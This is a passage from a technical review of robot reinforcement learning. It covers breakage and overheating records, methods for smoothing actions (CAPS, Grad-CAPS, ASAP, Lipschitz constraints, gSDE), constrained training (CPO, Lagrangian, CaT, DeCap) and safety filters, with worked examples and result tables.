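A later hand, the D'Manus, seems to have broken even less often. *All the Feels* (Bhirangi, DeFranco and colleagues, 2022) reports five breakages in more than 10,000 hours of use across three locations. Three were motor failures, one was a broken 3D-printed part and one was worn wiring. People without special expertise fixed each of them within half an hour. The overall rate is about 0.5 breakages per 1,000 hours. Counting only motor failures, it is about 0.3, roughly a seventh of the *ROBEL* rate.

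Bhirangi and colleagues don't state what controlled the hand during those hours, so the result can't be credited to learned controllers. In their own touch experiments, they moved the fingers with a noisy routine written by a person, and they left the learning of dexterous skills to future work. The hours also cover several versions of the hand. The record is good evidence that the hardware is durable, but it provides almost none about the harm done by reinforcement learning.

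### Building robots that can fall

Both hands are designed to be sturdy or easy to repair, so that they can take some rough treatment without the controller being restricted. A D'Claw costs about $3,500 and takes four hours to build, so a broken motor is a minor setback. Hardened steel gears would have changed the advice on exploration for Leo. Koryakovskiy and colleagues write that a robot with robust gears that takes little damage from falls could use the drifting noise, which gave the best walking.

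*Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to a two-legged robot with a learned controller. The robot has no arms, weighs 16 kg and stands 0.85 metres tall. Its gearboxes are steel, and most of its main structural parts are aluminium. The cables for most joints run through hollow shafts so that they don't rub against anything.

The team recorded 38 falls while testing and debugging the robot outdoors: 15 on unpaved roads, 14 on grass, 6 on stone-brick roads and 3 on a running track. They reported no hardware damage apart from two failures caused by loose screws and glue. After most falls, they had the robot running again in three to five seconds.

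The sturdy construction may not fully explain this result. Liao and colleagues also trained the policy with penalties for high torque, for rapid changes in the action, and for contact forces above a threshold, the last to protect the gearboxes. They didn't test the same robot with a policy trained without these penalties, so it's unclear how much the construction and the penalties each contributed.

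The record also lacks the total operating time, so we can't work out how often the robot falls. It does give a rough idea of the damage per fall. Two failures in 38 falls is encouraging, but with so few falls, the true risk of failure could be anywhere from below 1% to about 18% per fall.

These results may not carry over to larger robots either. The energy of a fall grows with weight and height, so an 80 kg humanoid twice as tall would hit the ground with about ten times the energy. Liao and colleagues chose a small robot partly because handling a full-size humanoid often takes a crane and several people, and its motors are powerful enough to severely injure someone nearby.

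### Overheated motors

Overheating is easier to study than gear breakage, because a motor can reach a dangerous temperature in minutes or seconds. *Olaf* (2025) compares two learned policies on a robot version of an animated character. With the policy whose reward ignored temperature, the motor that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to protect the motor.

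A second policy, trained with a reward term for temperature, heated the same motor much more slowly and followed the intended movements only slightly less accurately. In a separate test, the robot repeated the motion for an hour and the motor settled at about 77 °C. The policy kept the motor cooler mostly by giving up a little accuracy when the motor was already near its limit. The comparison between the two policies is stronger evidence about the effect of a reward than any of the breakage counts, because the robot and the task stayed the same.

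The evidence in *The Open Ant* (2026) is harder to connect to learning. The paper describes a four-legged research robot whose knee motors repeatedly gave overheating warnings in early experiments. To find the cause, the researchers loaded the robot so heavily that its joints couldn't move, then commanded a constant downward torque. One knee motor reached its 72 °C limit and shut down after about 30 minutes. A version with stronger motors performed better, and a heat sink kept it below its 80 °C limit.

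No learned policy chose the commands in that test, so it measures only what the motors can withstand. It is still relevant to a robot that braces its legs or pushes against an immovable object, because a motor can overheat without turning. Better hardware is again an alternative to retraining, though it adds weight and cost.

### What a fair comparison would take

A log of breakages can show which parts fail first and how long a robot lasts between repairs. It can also show that learning on real hardware is feasible, as *ROBEL*'s 14,000 hours do. It can't show by itself whether reinforcement learning caused the breakages. A conventional controller turning the same objects for the same number of hours might have broken just as many of the *ROBEL* motors, since pushing hard fingers against things strains the motors whatever the controller, or it might have broken hardly any.

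To compare the safety of learned and conventional controllers, a laboratory would have to run both on identical robots, with the same task, speed and definition of failure. Speed matters because a conventional controller could look safer just by moving more slowly. The laboratory should also count training time separately from time running the finished policy, because in the Leo simulations the gears wore out about three times as fast at the start of greedy learning as they did afterwards.

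Such a study would be slow. If the learned controller broke two motors per 1,000 hours and the conventional one broke one, a laboratory would need to run each controller for roughly 24,000 hours to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That is more than three times the combined hours of the two *ROBEL* laboratories. This helps explain why researchers turn to quantities they can measure sooner, such as motor temperature, predicted gear fatigue or the roughness of the commands. Each of these is only a proxy for breakage and can mislead. Judged by gear fatigue alone, for example, PADA looks like an almost complete success, because that measure doesn't include the thousands of extra falls.

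## Experiments on training for smooth actions

Most research on making learned controllers gentler tries to smooth their commands. Designers can subtract reward whenever the action changes, add a roughness penalty to the policy's loss function, limit how sharply the policy's actions change with its inputs, or explore with noise that changes slowly. They can also filter the trained policy's commands, but that can make a good policy unstable.

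### Penalising the action rate

The usual reward penalty squares the difference between the current action and the last one, then subtracts a multiple of the result:

reward = task reward − *w* × (*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁)²

If a joint's target moves by 0.5 in one step, the penalty is 0.25*w*. If the same movement takes five steps of 0.1, the penalties add up to only 0.05*w*, so the policy gets more reward by spreading the movement out. It can learn this reliably only if its last action is among its inputs, which is one reason designers often include it.

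Mysore and colleagues doubt that a policy reliably learns fine detail such as smoothness from a penalty, because the program has to learn the penalty's effect by trial and error. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) add in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* that smoothness rewards usually need extensive manual tuning for each robot. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses a limit instead of a penalty to encourage smoothness.

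### CAPS and its two terms

CAPS, short for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, leaves the reward alone and changes the objective that training maximises:

*J*(CAPS) = *J* − λT × LT − λS × LS

*J* is the ordinary objective, roughly the policy's expected future reward. The temporal term, LT, is the distance between the action for the current state and the action for the next state. The spatial term, LS, is the distance between the action for the current state and the action for a copy of that state with random noise added, about as much as the designers expect from the sensors. The weights λT and λS set how much each term matters.

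Suppose a sensor reading is 0.30 and the altered copy is 0.31. If the policy outputs 0.2 for one and 0.7 for the other, LS is 0.5. The two actions come directly from the network, so the program can calculate exactly how each weight affects LS and adjust the weights to reduce it, without extra information from the simulator. But both terms are averages over the states that come up in training, so they encourage smoothness without guaranteeing it in any particular state.

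To compare policies, Mysore and colleagues split each command signal into its frequencies and calculate a smoothness score:

Sm = 2 / (*n* × *f*ₛ) × the sum of *M*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ

Here *M*ᵢ is the strength of the signal at frequency *f*ᵢ, *n* is the number of frequencies and *f*ₛ is the number of commands per second. A lower score means smoother commands. A constant command scores zero, and a wobble at 40 cycles a second adds eight times as much to the score as an equally large wobble at 5. Scores from different tasks aren't necessarily comparable.

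CAPS lowered the score in all sixteen combinations of four simulated tasks and four learning algorithms. Average reward fell in nine and rose in seven. Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Lee, Cao and colleagues also tried sixteen combinations, with mostly different tasks, in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024). CAPS reduced the average change in action in only ten of these, but they were presenting a rival method and used only CAPS's temporal term.

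### The drone flights of 2020

Neuroflight, by Koch and colleagues, is the learned drone controller that overheated its motors despite a carefully engineered reward. It turns a pilot's requested rotation speeds into motor commands. Mysore and colleagues compared its best policy in flight with ten policies trained with CAPS and with a conventional PID controller, which adds a correction for accumulated error to the PD rule. They also flew policies trained with only one of the two CAPS terms. The table shows smoothness scores multiplied by 1,000.

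| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Score in simulation | Score in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by 79% compared with Neuroflight, which extends flight time on a 1.3 amp-hour battery from about 3.5 minutes to about 16. However, the mean tracking error rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second. Mysore and colleagues considered this acceptable for flight, but the conventional PID controller was nearly twice as accurate as CAPS and drew 8.07 amps, far closer to CAPS than to Neuroflight. The PID controller was arguably the best of the three for a pilot who cares about precision.

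Neuroflight's commands were already eleven times rougher than the PID controller's in simulation by this score, so the sim-to-real gap doesn't explain most of their roughness. The gap mattered more for policies trained with only the temporal term, whose score rose twentyfold on the real drone. Policies trained with only the spatial term stayed smoother but tracked badly.

In the comparison with Neuroflight, Mysore and colleagues both added the CAPS terms and reduced the reward to tracking error and a minimum thrust, so the whole reduction in current can't be attributed to CAPS. Their comparison in simulation is better evidence that the CAPS terms reduce oscillation, because only those terms differed. All ten CAPS policies could be flown, compared with only a handful of Neuroflight's.

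Drone researchers have continued to train for smooth actions. In *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control*, Yu and Lee (2025) trained policies for a 2.15 kg drone with temporal and spatial smoothing terms and a third term for the size of the action, then tested them in indoor flights. Their experiments compare network designs and don't isolate the effect of the smoothing.

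### Why filtering afterwards can backfire

A filter smooths commands by blending each one with earlier ones. This delays part of every command, and the policy has learned to control a machine without that delay.

In the one-dimensional tracking task, filtering the ideal policy's commands can make the point swing back and forth past the goal. The ideal policy outputs the exact distance to the goal. Suppose the goal is 1 away and a filter replaces each command with the average of the last five, counting commands before the start as zero. The policy first commands 1, but the filter sends 0.2, so the distance shrinks to 0.8. The point reaches the goal after three steps, but the average still includes the large early commands, so the point overshoots by 0.81. It then swings back and overshoots by 0.84 on the other side. Each swing is a few per cent larger than the one before.

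If the filter averages only four commands, the swings die out. They also die out at any smoothing strength with an exponential moving average, which blends each new command with the filter's previous output. So the same policy can be stable with one filter and unstable with another.

This fits what Mysore and colleagues saw when they put filters on a well-trained policy for this task. They had tuned the filters to work well with a PID controller. An exponential moving average caused slight overshoot and oscillation, while a finite impulse response filter, which takes a weighted average of a fixed number of recent commands, made the policy lose control completely. They suspect that the network had overfitted to the dynamics it trained on. That may be part of the cause, but in the worked example the delay alone is enough to destabilise a perfect policy. A conventional controller with the same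 response would fail too, but an engineer can turn down a PID controller's response by hand, whereas a neural network usually needs retraining.

When a policy is trained with the filter in place, the readings alone no longer determine what the machine will do next, because the filter's output also depends on past commands. In preliminary tests, policies trained this way failed to learn. Adding past states to the readings helped on simple tasks but not on the drone. A research group in Germany did train a robot's neck through a filter, so the method doesn't always fail.

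### Penalising zigzags instead of change

The temporal term in CAPS is the same for a car whose steering changes by +1, −1, +1, −1 as for one whose steering changes by +1, +1, +1, +1, although only the first zigzags. Lee and colleagues therefore developed Grad-CAPS, which penalises the size of the difference between consecutive changes. This is 2 at each point of the zigzag and 0 for the steady turn.

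They also adjust for scale. A change of +15 followed by −10 differs by 25, and a change of +3 followed by −2 differs by 5, though both have the same zigzag shape. Dividing by the net movement (5 and 1) gives 5 in both cases. For steadier movements of +15 then +10, or +3 then +2, the result is 0.2. The division breaks down when the net movement is close to zero, so the final formula is

L = |Δ*a*ₜ − Δ*a*ₜ₊₁| × tanh(1 / |*a*ₜ₊₁ − *a*ₜ₋₁|)

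where Δ*a* is the change from one action to the next and tanh is a function that keeps the multiplier below 1. A small constant prevents division by zero.

In simulation, the results depended on the task. On a running robot called Half-Cheetah, CAPS reduced the average change in action by 39% but also reduced the reward by 22%. Grad-CAPS kept the reward but reduced the change by only 10%. Grad-CAPS did better on a humanoid, making the actions 34% smoother and raising the reward by 6%. CAPS reduced the change in ten of the sixteen combinations, and Grad-CAPS did so in twelve.

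Unlike CAPS, Grad-CAPS doesn't penalise an action that keeps growing at a steady rate, such as a steadily harder push.

In January 2026, Kwak and Hwang questioned CAPS's use of random noise to create altered states. The noise can produce combinations of readings that the robot would never encounter, and smoothing the policy there may reduce performance without any benefit. Their method, ASAP (Action Smoothing by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States), treats two states as similar if the robot could have reached both from the same previous state and action. They prove that such states lie within a bounded distance of each other if the noise is bounded and the robot's response to it isn't too abrupt.

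The policy network gets a second output, a predictor, which sees only the previous state and estimates the action that the policy will take next. Because it can't know which of the possible states will follow, it learns roughly the average action over all of them. The training loss, which the program minimises, is

*J*(ASAP) = *J* + λS × LS + λP × LP + λT × LT

LS is the squared distance between the policy's action and the prediction, and it pulls the action towards the prediction. LP is the same distance but trains only the predictor. LT penalises zigzags, as in Grad-CAPS. Kwak and Hwang describe LT as taken directly from Lee and colleagues, but their printed formula puts tanh in the denominator, so it penalises an exact zigzag far more heavily than the original.

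With the PPO algorithm, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43.3% across six simulated tasks. The table shows two of these tasks, one with a one-legged hopping robot and one with a two-legged walking robot.

| Method | Hopper reward | Hopper score | Walker reward | Walker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 2,902 | 1.709 | 2,654 | 1.764 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.281 | 2,179 | 0.565 |
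| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.193 | 1,967 | 0.342 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.179 | 3,128 | 0.345 |

All three methods removed most of the roughness. The rewards are harder to rank because their standard deviations are around 1,000.

In a separate test with a simulated Franka arm, ASAP made the actions 31% smoother and reduced the average distance between the hand and its target from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. Smoothing can therefore improve accuracy when the task is to hold still. These papers include no hardware results for Grad-CAPS or ASAP.

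### Limiting the policy's steepness

To keep the policy's Lipschitz constant low, Chen and colleagues add a gradient penalty to the training loss. *DAMP* (2026), a humanoid project from October 2026, uses the same penalty and writes it as

L = the average of ‖∇ₛ log π(*a*|*s*)‖²

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, and ∇ₛ measures how fast its logarithm changes with the state. For a policy that draws a single action from a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation σ, the average is (slope ÷ σ)², where the slope is how fast the centre of the curve moves as the state changes. With σ = 0.1, a slope of 50 gives 250,000 and a slope of 5 gives 2,500, so the penalty falls mainly on the steepest parts of the policy.

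If training can adjust σ, it can also lower the penalty without flattening the policy. Doubling σ cuts the penalty to a quarter but makes the actions noisier. And because the penalty is an average, the policy can still be steep in rare states even when the penalty is low.

Chen and colleagues used this approach on four real humanoids, the Unitree H1, the Berkeley Humanoid and two Fourier robots. The robots walked over irregular ground and recovered from external forces.

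In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) build the limit into the network instead. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input. If three layers stretch by at most 4, 5 and 2, the whole network can magnify a change by at most 40, as long as the functions between the layers don't stretch anything. Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value lowers the network's limit to 1, and the designers can then scale the output to set the limit they want. This method uses less graphics-card memory than the gradient penalty, and the limit holds in every state, including those that never came up in training.

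A single limit has the drawback of applying even in states where the robot needs a steep response. *LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses a network whose limit varies with the state, and *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* applies the idea to walking. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on humanoids typically also used the same limit in every direction.

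An adaptive limit doesn't guarantee smooth actions. Kwak and Hwang tested LipsNet with the SAC algorithm on the hopping and walking robots, using a score where lower means smoother. LipsNet scored 0.838 on hopping, almost the same as SAC alone (0.856), and 0.915 on walking, slightly rougher than SAC alone (0.823). Adding ASAP's loss terms lowered LipsNet's scores to 0.381 and 0.485. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024) likewise found that hybrids of several methods did better than existing methods.

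### Smoother exploration

None of the methods described so far smooths exploration noise, so a robot learning on real hardware could still shake itself apart before it has a smooth policy. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) make this criticism of CAPS in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* and argue that it limits CAPS to training in simulation.

Their own method, generalised state-dependent exploration or gSDE, calculates the noise from the robot's state:

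*a* = μ(*s*) + θ × *z*(*s*)

μ(*s*) is the policy's own choice, *z*(*s*) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and θ is a set of random numbers that the program keeps for *n* steps before drawing new ones. While θ stays the same, the same state always gets the same noise, so the noise changes only as fast as *z*(*s*) does. With *n* = 1 the program draws new noise at every step, as in ordinary exploration. A large *n* is smoother but tries fewer alternatives.

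Raffin and colleagues measure roughness during training with a continuity cost, the average squared change in the action from one step to the next. It is scaled from 0 for a constant action to 100 for one that jumps between its limits at every step. On four simulated walking and running tasks with SAC, training with ordinary exploration noise gave a continuity cost between 3.6 and 5.1. When the noise was redrawn only every eight steps, the continuity cost was 15% to 33% lower across the four tasks, and the average reward was higher on three of them. Slowly drifting noise gave even smoother actions, but the robots learned less.

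They then trained the neck of David, a humanoid at the German Aerospace Center whose neck bends when motors pull on four tendons. Ordinary noise was damaging the tendons through friction, so the team stopped that test before the tendons broke. To replace it, they trained a policy for two hours with a filter that removed fast changes from the actions. They trained another policy for two hours with gSDE and compared both with an existing controller based on a model of the neck.

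| Controller | Position error (mm) | Orientation error (degrees) | Average change between steps (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gSDE | 2.65 | 2.85 | 0.20 |
| Trained with a filter | 1.98 | 3.53 | 0.38 |
| Model-based | 1.32 | 2.90 | 0.16 |

The three controllers were about equally precise, given how much their errors varied. The policy trained with the filter was almost twice as jittery as the gSDE policy, perhaps because the filter hid the effects of jitter during training. The model-based controller was at least as good as both policies, but it needed a detailed model of a soft structure that is hard to describe.

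gSDE wasn't the only protection. The team also included a small continuity cost in the reward, kept the tendon forces between 10 and 40 newtons and allowed them to change by at most 5 newtons per action. With gSDE, a four-legged robot called bert also learned to walk in about eight hours on a treadmill, and a small radio-controlled car learned to drive round a track in under half an hour, with a person ready to intervene. These are demonstrations without a comparison group, but they show that learning on a fragile robot is possible without a simulator.

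### Reacting in an emergency

A robot that changes its commands slowly may not catch itself when it trips, as Leo's extra falls suggest. Several smoothing experiments also suggest that slower changes can hurt performance. When Lee and colleagues had policies follow a target that jumps between two values, the CAPS policy smoothed over the jumps and scored 30% worse than the policy without smoothing. A higher weight on the temporal term made the CAPS policy worse at following waves. Kwak and Hwang think their method slightly lowered the reward on the hopping task because it smoothed too much where the robot needed fast changes.

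Whether smoothing slows a robot's reactions depends on the method. A Lipschitz limit lets the action change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the sensor readings. With a limit of 5, a sensor error of 0.01 can move the action by at most 0.05, while a stumble that shifts the readings by 0.4 can move it by up to 2. The robot can therefore ignore noise and still react strongly to a stumble. Trouble is more likely when the first sign of danger is small, such as the start of a slip, because the limit then allows only a small reaction. The temporal term in CAPS, by contrast, penalises a large change in action whatever caused it.

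Training conditions probably matter as much as the penalties. All of the penalties allow an abrupt action if enough reward depends on it, but a policy learns to act abruptly when necessary only if emergencies occur in training. If a simulated robot is never pushed, slow reactions don't reduce its reward.

Chen and colleagues' humanoids recovered from pushes, which is the best hardware evidence against the objection. But it doesn't show how large a push a smooth policy can withstand compared with a rougher one. The drone flights don't resolve the question either, because an average tracking error can hide a late response to a single gust. A direct test would apply the same sudden disturbances to the same robot under both policies and record reaction times and falls.

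### The missing measurements of component life

Mysore and colleagues conclude that CAPS significantly reduced the heating and wear of the drone's motors, but they report the current the motors drew, not how long the motors lasted. Raffin and colleagues call their continuity cost a proxy for wear. Kwak and Hwang cite research on oscillating bearings to argue that rough actions shorten the life of components, but they measure roughness in simulation. None of the three groups ran a smooth policy and a rough policy until a component failed.

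The damage to David's tendons, which the team saw happening and stopped, is the closest to direct evidence. In the preface to his thesis, *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, Raffin (2025) thanks the colleagues who helped him repair David and bert during his six years of research. Smooth exploration evidently didn't end the repairs, although those years included other experiments.

Action rate is also an imperfect guide to gear wear. A torque that alternates between 3 and 5 newton-metres changes by as much at each step as one that alternates between −1 and 1. Only the second reverses direction and knocks the gear teeth together, though the first puts more load on them. A smoothing method could therefore halve the action rate but leave most of the damaging reversals, or remove the reversals while barely changing the action rate.

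## Experiments on training under limits and on overriding unsafe actions

Training under limits lets designers set a maximum acceleration for a robot's elbow, such as 20 radians per second squared, which a smoothness penalty doesn't allow. The training program then looks for the policy that earns the most reward without exceeding that limit. Designers can also leave the training unchanged and add a component that replaces unsafe actions before they reach the motors.

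### Limits on an average cost

Most methods for training under limits start from the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which adds one or more costs to the usual reward:

maximise the expected total reward, while keeping the expected total cost ≤ *d*

For example, designers might set a cost of 1 for each fall and a limit *d* of 0.05, which allows one fall in twenty episodes on average.

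The Lagrangian method turns this limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ. The training program improves the policy for reward minus λ times cost, then updates the weight and repeats:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − *d*))

Here η sets how fast the weight λ changes. With η = 10, λ rises by 2 at each update if the robot falls 0.25 times per episode, and drops by 0.4 if it falls 0.01 times per episode. OpenAI's proposal to raise the collision penalty until a car meets its target rate works this way. The weight rises only after the robot has fallen too often, so the method offers little protection early in training.

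It doesn't remove the need for tuning either. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found that results depended strongly on the starting value of λ. The values they chose for seven tasks ranged from 10 to 5,000.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) is designed to keep the policy within its cost limit at every update. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward among those expected to stay within the limit. If the policy is already over the limit, CPO chooses a change expected to lower the cost. These estimates can be wrong because they come from a limited number of attempts.

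Log-barrier methods add a multiple of log(*d* − cost) to the objective, where *d* is the cost limit. If *d* is 1, the logarithm is −0.7 at a cost of 0.5 and −4.6 at a cost of 0.99, and it approaches minus infinity as the cost approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the policy back before it crosses the limit, and pushes harder the closer it gets. But an untrained policy is often already over the limit, where the logarithm is undefined, so designers need an extra mechanism, such as a limit that starts loose and tightens.

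In their standard form, all of these methods limit an average. If a robot arm presses on an object with 1 newton in 99 episodes and with 101 newtons in one, the average is 2 newtons. The policy then meets a limit of 2 newtons, although in one episode it pressed with about fifty times that force. Eckel and colleagues' objection to limits on expected harm applies here. For the same reason, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, consider CPO unsuitable for machines that must be safe in every state they visit.

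A policy trained under a limit may exceed it even on average. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated robots with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode: Half-Cheetah, the four-legged Ant and a model of Unitree's four-legged Go1. They used CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the PPO algorithm with the Lagrangian update. The table shows falls per episode at the end of training.

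| Method | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.007 | 0.103 | 0.956 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.001 | 0.326 | 0.377 |

Both methods met the limit on Half-Cheetah, where staying upright is easiest, and missed it on the other two robots. With CPO, the Go1 exceeded its limit by a factor of 19. It fell 37,364 times during training, more than twice as often as with PPO and no limit, and earned about a tenth of the reward that it did with PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues rule out poor tuning as the cause, but they didn't tune either method for these robots, so careful tuning might improve the results.

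A policy can also meet a limit that doesn't prevent unsafe behavior. In another test, the cost was 1 for every step the robot spent outside a region around its upright posture, with a limit of 5 per episode. CPO met this limit on the Ant, with an average of 4.2, but the Ant fell at least 11,119 times during training, compared with 838 when the cost counted falls. A collapsing robot is outside the region only briefly before the fall ends the episode, so the Ant probably spent too few steps there to exceed the limit.

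### Ending the episode at random

Designers can also set limits that apply at every control step. With *stochastic termination*, the program ends a training episode with a probability δ that grows with the size of the violation, and the robot loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. If the robot could still expect 100 points and δ is 0.375, the expected loss is 37.5 points. Three such steps in a row reduce its expected future reward to about a quarter of what it would have been.

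The program doesn't actually have to stop the episode. It can multiply each later reward by the probability that the episode would have lasted that long:

*J* = expected sum of γ^*t* × *r*ₜ × (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δₜ₋₁)

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Designers don't have to decide how many points of reward a newton-metre of torque is worth, because the loss is always a share of the reward the robot stands to earn. The policy can still break a limit if the extra reward outweighs the loss, and the loss is small when the robot has little reward left to earn.

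Researchers first used CaT (Constraints as Terminations) on four-legged robots. It gives the policy no signal until the robot has crossed a limit. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, from September 2026, presents a variant called DeCap (Decoupled Constraint-aware Policy), which starts to penalise the policy before the robot reaches that point. DeCap also sets separate limits for the upper and lower body, because the legs have to react quickly to uneven ground while the arms should stay steady enough to carry things.

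| Quantity | Upper-body limit | Lower-body limit |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate (rad/s) | 5 | 20 |
| Joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 20 | 600 |
| Joint torque (Nm) | 4 | 20 |
| Joint velocity (rad/s) | 1.5 | 10 |
| *p*, the termination probability on reaching a limit | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The upper body here means the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and the lower body includes the waist. The researchers chose the limits by measuring the movements of an ordinary walking policy. They set the lower-body limits near the observed range and the upper-body limits towards the bottom of the upper-body range, because balancing takes little arm movement.

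At each step, the program divides every quantity by its limit to get a ratio *x*, and calculates δ as follows:

- If *x* is below 0.7, δ = 0.
- If *x* is between 0.7 and 1, δ = *p* × (1 − (1 − *u*)²), where *u* = (*x* − 0.7) / 0.3.
- If *x* is 1 or more, δ = *p* + (1 − *p*) × (the excess over the limit ÷ a running average of the worst excess among the simulated robots), up to a maximum of 1.

An elbow that accelerates at 17 rad/s² against its limit of 20 has a ratio *x* of 0.85, so *u* is 0.5 and δ = 0.50 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.375. At 22 rad/s², the excess is 2. If the running average is 8, δ = 0.50 + 0.50 × (2/8) = 0.625. A knee at 17 rad/s² has a ratio of only 0.03, so it causes no penalty. When several quantities are near or over their limits, the program uses the largest δ.

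Unlike a log barrier, the curve stays finite at the limit, so training can start with a policy that breaks every rule. But it flattens out just below the limit. Going from 14 to 17 rad/s² raises δ by 0.375, while going from 17 to 20 raises it by only 0.125.

### DeCap in simulation and on a humanoid

The researchers trained each policy three times in simulation and tested it on flat ground. The comparison includes DeCap and two reward-based methods. One penalises changes in the action, and the other, "smoothness rewards", also penalises differences between successive changes. Lower figures are better in every column.

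| Method | Upper-body action rate | Upper-body acceleration | Lower-body action rate | Lower-body acceleration | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changes only | 4.57 | 19.36 | 11.99 | 44.61 | 0.28 |
| Smoothness rewards | 1.72 | 7.32 | 5.92 | 16.82 | 0.30 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 1.76 | 8.42 | 8.75 | 31.96 | 0.28 |
| CaT | 1.63 | 7.19 | 6.70 | 25.80 | 0.29 |
| Log barrier | 1.57 | 7.87 | 9.06 | 35.35 | 0.31 |
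| DeCap without the early penalty | 0.83 | 4.00 | 5.99 | 17.13 | – |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 3.80 | 5.02 | 14.13 | 0.30 |

DeCap moved the arms much more smoothly than any other method and followed the requested speed about as well. Even without the early penalty, it halved the arms' action rate compared with CaT, so most of the gain in smoothness came from the separate limits. But the CaT policy trained with the lower-body limits for its whole body, which let its arms accelerate thirty times as hard as DeCap's. None of the reward-based policies had a heavier penalty for the arms than for the legs. The results show that treating arms and legs differently helps, but not that limits do this better than well-chosen separate penalty weights for each would.

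For the legs, DeCap's advantage over smoothness rewards was small. Its action rate was 15% lower, but it used slightly more energy (6.90 against 6.87). The paper nevertheless claims that DeCap had the lowest values on every measure.

With DeCap, at least one arm joint still exceeded its acceleration limit in 0.10% of steps, compared with 0.15% for smoothness rewards and 7.9% for the simpler penalty. Raising the exponent in the formula from 2 to 3 halved these violations to 0.05% but increased the speed error from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second. An exponent of 6 increased the error further, to 0.38, without reducing these violations. Starting the penalty at 50% of the limit instead of 70% made training collapse, and the arm violations rose to 3.5%. The researchers name this sensitivity and the manual choice of limits as the method's main weaknesses.

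They then ran three of the policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid, three times each over the same walking route. With DeCap, the arms' action rate was 2.50 times lower than with smoothness rewards (0.10 against 0.25), and their acceleration was 2.18 times lower (1.75 against 3.82). The legs' action rate hardly changed (1.03 against 1.04), but the legs used 27% less energy. Each policy had only three runs and the action rates varied widely, so the factor for acceleration is more trustworthy than the one for action rate.

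With DeCap, a motion sensor on the wrist recorded 18% to 33% less rotation than with smoothness rewards across carpet, grass, gravel and slopes in both directions. The team also attached a 1.2 kg weight to the robot's right hand, which it had never carried in training. The robot finished every run by itself with DeCap, but with the comparison policy an operator had to step in to keep it stable. This result is the closest to a real mission failure, but the paper doesn't give the number of interventions.

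DeCap applies its limits only during training. On the G1, nothing in the method stops an arm joint from exceeding 20 rad/s², so avoiding this depends on how well the policy has learned to do so.

### Correcting one action at a time

A *safety filter* stays in place while the robot works. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues is a simple example. Designers choose a quantity to limit, such as the position of a robot relative to a wall. They let the machine take random actions for 1,000 episodes and train a small neural network on the records. For any state, the network estimates how strongly each part of the action affects the quantity one step later:

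next value ≈ current value + *g* · *a*

Here *a* is the action and *g* is the list of sensitivities, one for each part of the action. The dot means that the program multiplies the matching parts and adds up the results. If the predicted value exceeds the limit *C*, the layer makes the smallest correction that brings it back to *C*:

corrected action = *a* − *k* × *g*, where *k* = max(0, (current value + *g* · *a* − *C*) / (*g* · *g*))

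Suppose a ball is at position 0.8 and must not pass 0.9. The policy outputs a speed of 2 towards the wall and 1 along it, and *g* is (0.1, 0). The predicted position is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, which is 0.1 too far. So *k* is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, and the corrected action is a speed of 1 towards the wall and 1 along it. The ball reaches 0.9, and its motion along the wall hasn't changed.

The formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time. In a corner, correcting for one wall could push the ball into another, though Dalal and colleagues did not see this in their tests. When several limits matter at once, a program can find the smallest correction numerically.

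They tested the layer only in simulation, on four tasks. In two, the policy set the velocity of a ball that followed a moving target. In the other two, it fired a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. They trained each policy ten times, ran evaluation episodes throughout training, and counted no violations in those episodes when the layer was used.

They also tried penalising the policy for coming near a wall, using six widths for the penalised strip. At every width, a substantial share of episodes still ended in a violation, and the best width varied between tasks with no clear pattern. Without the layer, the spaceship policies never learned to reach the target, because the ship usually hit a wall, which ended the episode, before it could find the reward. The layer therefore improved performance as well as safety in these tasks.

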